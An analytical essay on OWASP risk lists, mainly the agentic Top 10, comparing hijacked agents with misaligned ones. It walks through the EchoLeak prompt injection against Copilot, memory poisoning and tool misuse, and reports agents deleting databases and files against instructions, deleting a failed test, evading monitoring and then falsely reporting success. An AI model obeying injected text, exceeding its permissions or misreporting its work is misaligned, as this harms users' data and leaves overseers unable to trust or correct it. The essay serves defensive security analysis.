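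Others objected to McGraw's column at the time. Route Fifty's columnist agreed that a company shouldn't rely on the Top 25 alone, but saw no harm in using it to set some priorities, and argued that removing the best-known errors forces attackers to look for weaknesses that may be harder to exploit. This is a good reason to fix easy bugs even if design flaws are just as common, provided that the design flaws are harder to find and use. Some are not, such as the one on that website, which anyone who knows a customer's date of birth could exploit.

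McGraw had helped to create the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which described how nine companies ran their software security programmes. In a mailing-list message titled *BSIMM*, Steven Christey of MITRE, which had helped to produce the Top 25, asked why the model included keeping a list of top bugs if McGraw thought such lists were a mistake (Christey, 2009).

McGraw responds in the same discussion, which Steven (2009) quotes at length in *BSIMM*. He explained that the companies' lists were different because each company had drawn up its list from its own code, often with static analysis tools. The company could then eliminate its most common bug and move on to the next. That is a reasonable answer, since his column had mainly attacked generic lists.

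But McGraw then admitted that all the companies' own lists he had seen contained only bugs, which left out about half of all defects. This weakens his case against generic lists, because these companies could list anything they liked and still left out design flaws. The more likely cause is the tools, which find bugs much more easily than design flaws. There were only nine companies, and some may have copied the habit from OWASP, but companies seem to neglect design flaws even without a generic list.

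John Steven, McGraw's colleague at Cigital, said that in his experience an uncustomised static analysis tool caught only 15–20% of everything an organisation eventually found. He also said that automated penetration testing tools exercised less than 9% of the code. He still called generic lists "a great place to start" for a company with no security programme, and expected companies that outgrew them to write their own.

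OWASP added "Insecure Design" to the web list in 2021, twelve years after McGraw's column, and ranked it fourth. In the proposed 2025 edition it dropped to sixth, according to *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025). The entry answers part of McGraw's criticism, because a security manager can cite it when asking for time to review a design. It doesn't make insecure design easier to test for, though. Veracode lists it among the categories in which its tests find flaws, but a tool can only report design flaws that leave some trace in the software.

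### Business logic and request forgery

A business-logic flaw lets someone misuse a feature that works as its programmers intended, as when the web shop's customers could combine five 20% discount codes to get goods for free. Such flaws are hard to put on a list because they depend on each company's own rules. Injection looks much the same in a shop and a hospital, but whether combining discount codes is a flaw depends on what the shop wants to allow. McGraw recommended basing security tests on a company's own requirements and on "abuse cases", which describe how somebody might misuse a feature. This approach suits business logic better than any general list could.

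If companies neglect business logic flaws because lists leave them out, naming the flaws should lead to better testing. The payment card standard now names attacks on business logic, but a company can comply largely through paperwork, without improving its testing. If companies neglect these flaws because they are hard to test for, the neglect should persist even when companies write their own lists. McGraw's observation fits this second explanation, although he was talking about design flaws in general, and so does the coupon flaw that scanners missed.

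Some flaws are probably neglected mainly because they are hard to test for, and leaving them off risk lists makes the neglect somewhat worse. Suppose a shop can afford either a yearly scan or a week of an experienced tester's time. If its largest client asks for results against the OWASP Top 10, the shop will buy the scan. Nobody will then test the shop's discounts, even though neither the shop nor the client decided that they don't matter.

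The repair figures are inconclusive because they mostly exclude this kind of flaw. CISA's catalogue only includes flaws that have a standard identifier, and a flaw in one shop's discount rules will rarely get one. Veracode's pass rate has a similar gap.

Server-side request forgery is easier to define and to test. Suppose the same shop lets suppliers enter the web address of a product photo, and its server then fetches the photo. An attacker could enter an address inside the shop's private network, and the server would fetch and return whatever is there, perhaps a page of passwords. A tester can check for this by entering the address of a computer they control and seeing whether the shop's server contacts it. The tester still has to find a feature that fetches addresses, but the same test works on many sites.

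Because companies can test for request forgery, leaving it off the list could in principle have done more harm than leaving out business logic. But practitioners ranked it first in the survey that put it on the web list in 2021, so at least the respondents had learned about it without OWASP's help. Their employers may still have spent too little on it. Checking that would require data on how many companies tested for request forgery before and after 2021, and how quickly they fixed what they found.

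Adding request forgery to the OWASP list didn't eliminate existing cases. In 2023, Edwards found that CVE-2021-40438, a request forgery flaw in the Apache web server, was more common than 99.7% of the other flaws that Bitsight tracks. Apache's popularity and slow patching explain this better than neglect of request forgery does. A company could fix the flaw by installing an update, without knowing what kind of flaw it was or whether OWASP had listed it.

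OWASP's 2025 edition merged request forgery into "Broken Access Control," which creates a small natural experiment. If having its own entry made companies pay more attention to request forgery, they should now test for it and fix it less. Veracode's latest data can't show whether this has happened because its researchers still used the 2021 list. For now, the list seems to have reflected practitioners' existing concerns more than it created them.

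### Spending on agent security

None of these studies breaks down spending on AI agents by type of risk, so they can't show whether companies in 2025 and 2026 spent more on preventing hijacked agents than on preventing failures that involve no attacker. Moore and colleagues conducted their interviews a decade before the agentic list appeared, and Edwards and Veracode measured flaws in ordinary software.

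Even in a good survey, spending on hijacked agents would be hard to separate from spending on failures without an attacker. Suppose the law firm from earlier spends £30,000 on a filter for hostile emails, £20,000 on limiting what its assistant can delete and £10,000 on backups. The filter protects only against attackers, while the limit and the backups also help when there is no attacker. The firm could truthfully report anything from £30,000 to £60,000 as spending on hijacked agents. For failures without an attacker, it could report £30,000, or nothing if it regards backups and permissions as ordinary IT costs. Researchers would learn more by asking companies what they bought and which failures they tested it against than by asking how much they spent on each entry of a list.

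A vendor's survey could easily overstate the imbalance. A company that sells filters might count filters as agent security but leave out backups, which its customers would probably have bought anyway.

Experience with CISA's catalogue still gives some reason to expect an imbalance. Companies seem to act fastest when a list names a specific flaw, supplies a remedy and sets a deadline. A vendor can sometimes provide all three for an attack on an agent, for example by closing one route through which hostile emails reach an assistant. The assistant that deleted 1,500 files couldn't have qualified for the catalogue, because there was no attacker and perhaps no update to install. The firm would have had to decide for itself to limit the assistant's deletions, and to fund the work without a deadline to justify it.

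## What the agentic list says about hijacked and misaligned agents

The law firm's head of security could cite the agentic list to justify funding a limit on deletions if one of its ten entries covers an assistant that deletes files without being attacked. The likeliest candidate is the last entry, "Rogue Agents", which people at OWASP have described in conflicting ways. In the launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote of "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". A month later, Sotiropoulos's summary slides described "compromised or malicious agents" acting as insider threats. The deletion fits the launch post's description well but the later one less well, because nobody had compromised the firm's assistant.

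### Ten entries and their ancestors

The table condenses the descriptions in Sotiropoulos's slides. He doesn't match each entry to an older weakness, so the last column is open to argument.

| Entry | What happens | Is an attacker required? | Nearest older weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack | Planted text redirects the agent's objective or plan | Yes | Injection |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses permitted tools in a harmful way or sequence | Usually, though an ambiguous request could be enough | Confused deputy |
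| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits access that the agent inherited and didn't need | Yes | Broken access control |
| ASI04 Supply chain | The agent loads a compromised or fake tool, model or other component | Yes | Software supply chain failures |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Usually | Code injection |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False material in the agent's memory steers later tasks | Yes | Stored injection, planted now and triggered later |
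| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | Someone forges, alters or replays a message | Yes | Missing authentication or encryption |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | No | Poor isolation of faults |
| ASI09 Exploitation of human trust | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent | Not necessarily | Phishing and other social engineering |
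| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts independently | Descriptions conflict | Insider threat, if someone has compromised the agent; otherwise none |

Nine of the ten entries in the agentic list are recognisable versions of older problems in ordinary security or software engineering. Half of the tenth is too, since a compromised agent is much like a bribed employee. By this count, the list is mostly application security in a new setting.

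A stricter test is whether the old fix still works, and only four entries clearly pass it: identity and privilege abuse, supply chain, unexpected code execution, and insecure communication. Companies already know how to restrict an access key, check where a component came from and authenticate messages between programs. For unexpected code execution, Sotiropoulos gives the example of Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent. It visits an attacker's web page and follows an instruction there to download and run a script. The script runs inside a container, a sealed-off environment for software, but escapes because the container is misconfigured. Although the trick that fools the agent is new, the escape is an old problem that proper configuration should prevent.

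The old fixes don't work nearly as well for goal hijack, tool misuse, memory poisoning and exploitation of trust. A website can protect visitors from stored cross-site scripting by converting the attacker's code into harmless text. Conversion can't make a false pricing rule in an agent's memory harmless, because the agent has to treat its memory as information. In Sotiropoulos's example of tool misuse, an agent can "clean old items" from a set of records, and an attacker's input tricks it into treating valid records as old. The agent deletes them and emails the data to an outsider. It has permission for every step, so a permission check wouldn't stop it.

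Cascading failures are a borderline case because existing fixes only partly work. Engineers have long used circuit breakers, which cut off a failing part before it takes down the rest of the system. Limiting how fast agents can act would still help, but a breaker that waits for an error message won't react when an agent confidently raises a false alarm. So four of the ten risks are familiar weaknesses with known fixes, or five counting cascading failures.

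Prompt injection is a new problem that accounts for much of the list. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP connects it to six of the ten entries. The list is therefore less varied than it looks, and it mostly concerns attacks. Of the ten short summaries in Sotiropoulos's slides, only the one for cascading failures explicitly allows for an accident, in the phrase "single fault or malicious event".

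### EchoLeak and the agent's goals

The main example of goal hijack is EchoLeak, a 2025 email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Sotiropoulos explains it through a variant whose details may differ from the original.

In the variant, an attacker emails someone at a company and hides instructions in the thread. When the recipient later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot also processes the hidden text, which includes a request to "reply with the full conversation and include earlier attachments". Copilot then switches from summarising the thread to collecting old emails and attachments and sending them outside the company. Sotiropoulos calls this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open a link or a file.

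Copilot could reach the old emails and attachments because it used the victim's own permissions, so an access check would have shown an authorised account reading its own mail. Sotiropoulos concludes that zero trust, which means checking every request instead of trusting whatever is inside the company's network, "still matters but alone is not enough".

The hidden request was also fairly ordinary, since a colleague who joined the thread late might ask for the full conversation with attachments. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) includes this resemblance in its definition of goal hijacking, in which an adversary's instructions look like part of the legitimate task but quietly redirect the agent's final goal. A filter that searches for suspicious wording could easily miss such instructions.

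According to Help Net Security, the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can leak data after a single injected prompt. The law firm's assistant had all three, and removing any one of them would have prevented the leak of the merger files.

In EchoLeak, Copilot served an attacker's goal instead of the user's. The user wanted a summary, and the attacker wanted the attachments. Copilot followed instructions as it normally does, but they came from the attacker, so the failure doesn't require Copilot to have an unintended goal of its own.

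One way to tell a hijack from misalignment is to remove the hostile text and run the task again. Without the hidden request, Copilot would presumably have summarised the thread. The law firm's assistant had no hostile text to remove, so it might well delete files again given the same job and deadline. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) applies a similar test to reported incidents, rebuilding each one alongside a matched version that lacks only the suspected cause. It finds that most of the incidents that caused real-world harm had no attacker.

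A model that obeys strangers could already be called misaligned, because its developer never wanted it to do that, and some security writers use the word this way. Microsoft's 2025 *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) defines misalignment as an agent's pursuit of a purpose that its user or creator doesn't want, whether the cause is a flaw in the model or an attack. Sotiropoulos likewise describes the result of memory poisoning as "persistent misalignment".

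The objection has some merit, since better training could make models less likely to obey strangers. But a hijacked agent and a misaligned one should behave differently afterwards. The next email could redirect the hijacked agent to the opposite task, while the misaligned agent would keep producing the same kind of unwanted result even from clean inputs, so blocking attackers would not help.

### What makes an agent "rogue"

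Sotiropoulos's slides contain both readings of ASI10. The summary page, labelled "Release Candidate", has the phrase "compromised or malicious agents". On the page about the entry itself, he describes an agent that "becomes misaligned or compromised", and he gives behavioural drift as a possible cause, along with repeated injections and compromised components. The summary may be an older draft, but its wording still appears in *Rogue agents*, a lesson from the security vendor Snyk, which defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised". Aikido, another vendor, uses "compromised or misaligned".

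Snyk and PointGuard AI both describe ASI10 as covering an agent's loss of "behavioral integrity" once it starts to diverge from its purpose, rather than the intrusion that may have caused it. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant send out files once, that is a goal hijack. If the assistant then keeps sending files every night, it has also gone rogue. On this account, the 1,500 deleted files belong under ASI10 because the agent's conduct defines the entry, whatever the cause.

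Snyk's main example shows how hard it can be to separate the causes. A fictional agent called Indexer classifies a company's documents so that staff and other agents can search them. It comes across a poisoned page that looks like an internal memo, recommends broad coverage, and treats "engagement" as the best sign of a document's value. Nothing in the page resembles a command, but Indexer adopts it as a lasting interpretation of its job.

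Indexer then starts following links to documents outside its approved collections, which its permissions allow. Other agents come to rely on its larger index. Indexer marks security advisories as low relevance because hardly anyone opens them, and a compliance review misses a known vulnerability. Investigators find no malicious code and no forbidden action.

The test of removing the hostile text doesn't give a clear answer here. Indexer would not have drifted without the memo, but once it has changed how it interprets its job, deleting the memo may not change it back. An honest memo from a well-meaning product team could have started the same drift without any attacker.

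Several of the other examples support the launch post's reading. The Replit incident, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues chose themselves, involved no attacker. PointGuard AI and Aikido both describe a cost-cutting agent that deletes backups, again with no attacker. But Aikido also mentions an agent that keeps leaking data after one prompt injection, which does involve an attacker.

Snyk adds the case of Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update left one server running code from 2003. The example is a stretch, since the software hadn't learned any aims. If such a plain error makes a system "rogue", the entry covers almost any automated system that does a lot of damage.

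The recommended safeguards sound more like a response to a break-in. *Preventing Rogue AI Agents* quotes OWASP's advice to check logs for "stealth infiltration", have watchdog agents look for collusion, and revoke a rogue agent's credentials. But logs and revoked credentials are useful whatever made the agent misbehave. Velida, a developer who applied the entry to a small health-tracking app, mostly had mundane causes in mind, such as a model update that changes how the agent picks its tools, a bug in the surrounding software, or an accidental edit to the agent's instructions.

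On balance, the evidence supports reading ASI10 as also covering agents that misbehave without an attacker, although the one-sentence summary obscures this. A busy security manager may read only that summary and conclude that the remedy for rogue agents is better intrusion detection.

The manager might not reach ASI10 at all. In another slide, Sotiropoulos suggests which entries to focus on for each type of agent. For assistants built into office software, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, he picks goal hijack, memory poisoning and exploitation of trust. He adds rogue agents (ASI10) for coding tools such as Replit, single agents built in-house, and multi-agent systems. The law firm's assistant is most like Copilot, so a firm that followed this advice would prepare for the leak and could easily overlook the deletion.

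Researchers interpret the entry in even more ways. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* shortens it to "rogue agent misalignment". *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of threats to a popular open-source agent, treats rogue behaviour as an internal failure of alignment that needs no attacker. One cause it gives is the loss of an instruction when an agent on a long task compresses its earlier messages to save space. But if reminding the agent of that instruction would correct its behaviour, this is an error and not misalignment.

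Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, count an agent as rogue if an adversary operates it, so an agent that perfectly obeys a criminal gets the same label as one that defies its owner. Counting the incidents under ASI10 is not enough to measure how common misalignment is.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking doesn't have its own entry. PointGuard AI lists it among the common patterns of ASI10 and gives the deleted backups as the example. Snyk describes a very similar pattern, "proxy optimization", in which an agent pursues a measurable stand-in for its real goal, as Indexer did with engagement.

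Sotiropoulos doesn't use the term "reward hacking" in his summaries of the ten entries. He comes closest in a slide about deceptive behaviour, where he sums up an OpenAI paper by writing that an emphasis on supplying answers makes hallucinations worse. If training rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance, a model will learn to guess, which is a form of reward hacking.

Whether the deleted backups count as reward hacking depends on the definition, because the cost-cutting agent exploits a target its owner set rather than a measure used in training or testing. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) uses a broader category, in which an agent meets a success criterion while violating the intent behind it. Deleting the backups easily fits this category. The taxonomy has separate categories for goal hijacking by an adversary and for an agent that conceals its departures from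 its constraints. These categories are much closer to the distinction the law firm needs than a single entry for rogue agents.

Even academic taxonomies can blur the distinction between hijacked and misaligned agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists the attacker's position for each threat, and its entry for reward hacking is "None (emergent)". But it groups deceptive alignment with sleeper agents, which are models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and attributes the whole category to an attacker in the supply chain. Deceptive alignment usually means that a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims, which could happen without anyone tampering with it. A company that took the survey's threat model literally would check its suppliers for sabotage but not consider that an honest supplier could sell it a deceptively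 aligned model.

### False alarms and misplaced trust

Cascading failures (ASI08) can happen without any attacker. In Sotiropoulos's example, a company uses several agents to defend its network, and one of them mistakes harmless traffic for the start of an attack. It may have hallucinated the threat, or somebody may have fed it a false alert. The other agents accept the warning and start isolating parts of the network, which causes an outage.

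Such a system can be fragile even if its agents rarely make mistakes. Suppose the first agent assesses 1,000 events a day and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of them. That is about one false alarm a day, which is a nuisance if the alarms go to a human analyst. But if the other agents act on every alarm automatically, the company could have an outage every day.

Sotiropoulos's explanation of how cascading failures arise doesn't fit his example. The explanation describes attackers planting false content in an agent's memory and repeats his explanation of memory poisoning almost word for word, so it is probably a copying mistake. Even so, somebody who relied on it would prepare for the wrong cause.

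Each agent in the example does its job using bad information, so none of them is misaligned. Snyk clearly distinguishes a cascading failure, which spreads bad data, from a rogue agent, which spreads a changed interpretation of its task.

The name of ASI09, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", implies that somebody is exploiting the trust, and Sotiropoulos's summary attributes this to attackers. In his example, a poisoned memory leads Copilot to assure a finance worker that a payment to a supplier complies with company policy, and the worker approves the payment, which is fraudulent. If Copilot had made up the policy check without a poisoned memory, the worker would have seen the same assurance and approved the same payment. The launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues could also cover this case, because it mentions no attacker when it describes polished explanations that misled people.

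ASI09 could therefore cover part of what went wrong at the law firm. The assistant reported that the job was finished. If the solicitor believed it, the firm might not look for the missing files until its backups had expired. The effect on the solicitor is the same whether the report came from an error or from a learned habit of claiming success.

The last three entries on the list (cascading failures, exploitation of trust and rogue agents) thus leave the most room for failures without an attacker.

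### From separate threats to ten entries

OWASP's February 2025 taxonomy listed goal manipulation and misalignment separately. Tech Jack Solutions, which publishes guidance on AI security, lists an earlier set of 15 threats from the taxonomy, including "Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation" (T6) and "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors" (T7). It sensibly relates goal manipulation to prompt injection on the LLM list. It relates misaligned behaviour to misinformation, which is a poor match for an agent that deletes files, but the LLM list had little that fit better.

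The agentic list doesn't use the names "goal manipulation" or "misaligned behaviour". Judging by the content of the entries, goal manipulation became goal hijack with little change, while misaligned behaviour went mostly into rogue agents and overlaps with goal hijack and exploitation of trust. The coverage table in Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* is consistent with this. It lists goal manipulation (T6) and goal hijack (ASI01) among the risks the guardrail covers, but omits misaligned behaviour (T7) and rogue agents (ASI10).

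The main thing lost in the Top 10 is a heading that names misalignment. A reader skimming the 2025 taxonomy learns that an agent may deceive people or work towards the wrong aim, but the same reader might take "Rogue Agents" in the Top 10 to mean intruders.

One gain is that ASI10 also covers agents that collude or copy themselves, as well as the lasting effects of an attack, so a company can classify an incident there without first establishing its cause. Another change clearly helped with failures that involve no attacker. The earlier taxonomy's "Cascading Hallucination Attacks" was a confusing name because a hallucination needs no attacker. The agentic list replaced it with "Cascading Failures", which covers any fault that spreads.

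OWASP kept the older threat taxonomy and updated it when it launched the Top 10. The December 2025 version still has a separate threat for misaligned and deceptive behaviour. The longer description of that threat already mixed attackers with agents that misbehave on their own, so the Top 10 didn't introduce the confusion.

OWASP has since given a reason for treating the two together. In a 2026 report on the state of agent security, summarised by Help Net Security, it argues that AI safety and AI security can no longer belong to separate teams when agents act on real company data. It again cites Replit, whose agent deleted a database unprovoked, using permissions that an attacker could also exploit through prompt injection.

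This is a good argument for joint work on permissions, since the law firm needs only one limit on deletions. The argument is weaker for incident response. If a team assumes an attacker was responsible, it will search the emails for hostile text, find nothing or the wrong text, change the passwords, and give the same assistant the same job again.

### How Microsoft and MITRE draw the boundary

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) defines security failures as those that cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity. Safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and often harm users or society. Bryan and colleagues list 27 failure modes in the taxonomy, 16 under security and 11 under safety. The safety failures include hallucinations, misread instructions and the amplification of bias.

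One of the safety failures closely resembles the law firm's deletion. An agent assigned to add entries to a database that is running out of space deletes all the existing entries to make room. Bryan and colleagues describe this as an agent putting its objective ahead of the safety of users or other systems.

Still, because Microsoft divides failures by the type of harm, its two groups can't reliably separate attacks from an agent's own misconduct. Deleting a database makes the data unavailable, so it should count as a security failure under Microsoft's own definition. The security failures include a case in which nobody attacked the agent. A manager asks an agent with access to the company's personnel system for advice about an underperforming employee, and it dismisses the employee.

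Bryan and colleagues classify misalignment as a possible effect of a failure, not as a failure in its own right. They list it as a possible effect of all six security failures that are unique to agents, every one of which involves an attacker. But they don't list it for the agent that wipes its database, which is the clearest example of misalignment in the taxonomy. The only effects they mention there are harm to users and a loss of trust.

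In June 2026 Microsoft added seven failure modes to its list, including goal hijacking. All seven concern security: six are ways to attack or manipulate an agent, and the seventh is an agent revealing details of its own design that attackers can use. Microsoft based the revision on a year of work by its red team, specialists who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. Because a red team spends its time attacking, its work is good evidence about which attacks succeed but can't show that failures without an attacker are rarer or less serious.

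Microsoft and OWASP did not work in isolation, so Microsoft's addition of goal hijacking is not independent confirmation of OWASP's first entry. Pete Bryan and Dan Jones of Microsoft's red team sat on the review board for the agentic list, which OWASP published six months before Microsoft revised its taxonomy. Microsoft's taxonomy also cites OWASP's earlier work. Both organisations may still be right about goal hijacking.

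MITRE ATLAS has a simpler boundary because it catalogues only attacks on AI systems. According to Microsoft, it grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a 2020 catalogue of AI security failures by Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations. An agent that deletes files by itself uses no attack technique, so ATLAS has no category for it. In 2024, before the agentic list existed, the security company Trend Micro observed that accidental failures often come from a weakness that is neither an ATLAS technique nor an OWASP vulnerability.

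Trend Micro preferred a collection of AI risks that records whether a human or an AI caused each risk, whether it was accidental or deliberate, and when it occurred. Such labels would resolve much of the confusion over ASI10. The entry could still cover a criminal's agent, a hijacked assistant and an assistant that deletes files to meet a deadline, and anyone studying misalignment could pick out the third.

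### Cisco's criticism and the case for a short list

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which came out in the same month as the agentic list, calls the scope of OWASP's two AI lists "intentionally (and narrowly) limited". Cisco objects that the lists offer little on most of an AI system's life cycle or on harmful content, lack detail about how attacks appear in practice, and will be hard for companies to derive controls from. Cisco was promoting its own broader framework, so it had a reason to emphasise these gaps. But it also had a representative on the agentic list's review board, and it credits both lists with turning scattered research into "accessible, testable categories".

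"Testable" is generous in the case of ASI10, since an auditor can test the limits on an agent much more reliably than its aims.

The criticism about the life cycle is the most relevant to misalignment. By the time the law firm buys an assistant, the developer has already decided what to reward in training, and the firm can only limit the consequences. A framework that covered the whole life cycle could include questions for the developer about how it scored the practice jobs and whether it checked what had happened to the files.

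The same fact also supports a narrow list, because the law firm has no use for detailed advice on training a model. HUMAN Security, a vendor, argues that the Top 10 has a "narrower, more operational role" than a map of everything an attacker could target, because it picks out risks that already cause incidents as companies start using agents in earnest. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* says the list gives security teams and business managers a common language. Microsoft lists 27 failure modes, including a user's romantic attachment to an agent, and a small firm is more likely to finish reading about ten risks.

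I would not expect a longer list to serve such a firm better, but a short list can be clear about causes.

OWASP could add to ASI10's one-sentence summary that an agent can go rogue with no attacker involved, and give the deleted backups as an example. This wouldn't require an extra place on the list. The law firm's head of security could then quote the summary when asking for a limit on what the assistant may delete.

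## How well the lists match recorded agent failures

Clearer wording would not help much if the agentic list left out the failures that actually happen. Kumar and colleagues collected public reports of agents going wrong for the Agent Incident Registry, which opens with the Copilot leak and the Replit deletion, and checked whether each report fit an entry on the list.

The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, legal records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicate reports of the same event left 487 records, disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needed a page that the team could open and quote to establish what had happened. Another 52 leads had no such page, so the team left them out of the figures.

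One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, checked them all. This check could catch slips but doesn't show whether two people working separately would have agreed. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain nothing about how the safeguards performed. Better reporting would help, but no standard exists for reporting security incidents that involve agents, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which gathers the views of 23 experts.

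### Why every record fits

Kumar and colleagues marked 36 records as outside the agentic list's scope. Most of these concern machines that don't use generative AI and that misjudged their surroundings. Each of the other 451 records received at least one of the list's ten codes.

The rules for assigning codes made this high coverage almost inevitable. A record counts as tool misuse if the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its privileges. It counts as a rogue agent if the agent behaved harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope. Nearly every harmful action by an agent is either within its limits or outside them, so a record would get a code even if the agent failed in a way that nobody had thought of yet.

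The 451 records have 964 codes between them, and 350 records have more than one. A record needs only one loose match to count as covered, so allowing several codes per record makes coverage weaker evidence that the lists match the failures.

The rule for rogue agents is especially loose because it also covers agents that obey a criminal. A limit on deletions could protect the law firm's files, but it wouldn't stop a criminal's agent from sending fake invoices.

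Kumar and colleagues treat the codes as an index for finding similar cases, and they warn that complete coverage is "not independent validation". For a harder test, two security teams could separately read the same 50 records, choose one entry for each and name the safeguard they would add. If they often chose the same entry but named very different safeguards, the entry would be too broad to help anyone choose a safeguard.

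### Attacks, disclosures and real harm

The registry gives more information about whether an attacker was involved. It sorts events by how they became public and separately records whether anyone suffered a real consequence.

| Type of record | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 |
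| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up 285 of the 487 records but only five of the 184 cases of real harm. Nearly all of those cases came from attacks or from failures without an attacker, in similar numbers.

At least 44 of the 92 failures without an attacker come from systems that don't use generative AI, mostly physical machines. A fairer comparison for the agentic list uses the 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action. Of these, 81 involved real harm. Adding up the registry's counts for each level of autonomy shows that 34 of the 81 (42%) were failures without an attacker: 4 for assistants, 1 for systems that need approval, 16 for partly autonomous systems and 13 for fully autonomous ones. Another 44 were attacks in real use, and the remaining three were disclosures or demonstrations.

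Only 38 of the 336 records, or 11%, are failures without an attacker, because researchers publish so many weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. Ranking risks by the number of such records would therefore give these failures much less weight than ranking them by harm. OWASP's incident data for the LLM list may have this problem, since much of it comes from vulnerability databases.

The law firm can't use the 42% to estimate how likely its assistant is to delete files, because nobody knows how many assistants have done similar work without trouble. The figure may also be a poor estimate of the share among all harmful failures. The owner of a deleted database notices quickly, but the victim of a data leak may never find out, which would make attacks look rarer than they are. Small mistakes that employees quietly fix are also unlikely to reach the registry, which would have the opposite effect.

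The share of records with real harm also depends heavily on the choice of sources. One security research site supplies 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involve real harm. Leaving the site out raises the share from 24% to 31%.

Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Such a company benefits from a long catalogue of failures, and its staff may be quicker to recognise failures its products address. It's less obvious why they would exaggerate the share of failures that involved no attacker, though a vendor could sell protection against those too.

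*Replication of Agentic Security Events* found a much higher share, with no attacker in 62 of its 72 incidents with real-world harm (86%). It covers only events first reported since January 2025 in which an agent acted through a tool. Both collections include the Replit deletion, but they use different dates and definitions, and the gap between 42% and 86% suggests how much those choices affect the result.

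The failures people find also depend on where they look. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 complaints about AI agents from GitHub, Hacker News and the forum LessWrong. The most common specific label is "overeagerness", at 43%, and 17% of the complaints involve destructive actions. An AI model assigned the labels, and nobody has verified the complaints. The complaints were collected to find misbehaving agents, so they can't show that attacks are rare. But a risk list based on them would probably have several entries for an agent's own conduct.

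Calculating a failure rate requires records of both sessions that went wrong and sessions that didn't. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Around 2% of sessions included a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and around 2% included a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. At that rate, a company running 50 sessions a day could expect about one of each daily. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the tests had been converted. The law firm's assistant did much the same with its files. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so the rate may not hold elsewhere. Most such cases might also do no lasting damage.

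### A benchmark made of attacks

The registry can also show what a security test leaves out. InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 test cases combining 17 tools a user might call with 62 attacks. In every case, the attacker's instruction is in the material the tool returns to the agent. Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with their records and found that InjecAgent omits failures that occur without an attacker. By their mapping, it also covers only three of the registry's twelve types of target: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

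InjecAgent is meant to measure indirect prompt injection, so leaving out other failures isn't a flaw. But a company could easily take a good score as evidence that an agent is safe in general. For example, the law firm's assistant could resist all 1,054 attacks and still delete 1,500 files.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that tests for such failures should vary the workload, the state of the system, the permissions and the chances of recovery, without using any hostile text. For the law firm, this could mean an impossible deadline, a nearly full drive, permission to delete everything and a missing backup. These conditions are ordinary, and a tester could set them up without knowing anything about attackers.

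### The Replit deletion

The Replit deletion of July 2025 fits at least two entries under the registry's rules. OWASP puts it under rogue agents, which makes sense because the agent did something its user had forbidden. It is also tool misuse, since the agent's access allowed the commands it ran. Identity and privilege abuse fits more loosely. The agent had credentials for the live database while doing development work, but nobody stole or exploited them.

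These entries explain how the agent could do so much damage. The user had told it not to make changes, but its credentials still allowed them. The entries don't explain why the agent deleted the database.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* tested one possible cause of the incident, a database shared by the agent's development work and the live site. The researchers rebuilt the incident as a software project during a freeze on changes and asked agents to fix a bug. The project's automated tests used the live database in one version and a temporary database in the other. Agents built on current models wiped live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one.

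An agent can cause this kind of loss by running routine tests if it misses what they are connected to, which seems more like error than misalignment. Across the replications, a warning that named both the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for all five models, as one would expect if the agents had overlooked the hazard. But a note that gave only the fact left most of the harm in place, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation.

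The rebuilt version also differs from the original, in which Replit's agent reportedly made up a maintenance task. The researchers had no access to the company's logs. Their experiment shows that a shared database is enough to produce such a deletion, but the one at Replit may have had another cause.

The agent's false account of its actions is harder to classify. Under the registry's rule, exploitation of trust requires a person to take the harmful action after relying on the agent, but here the agent had already taken it. The remaining option is the entry for rogue agents, which includes deceptive behaviour. That entry therefore covers both a deletion that was probably an error and a false report that may have been concealment. Separating the two databases could prevent another deletion, but it wouldn't make the agent's reports trustworthy.

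### The Hugging Face break-in

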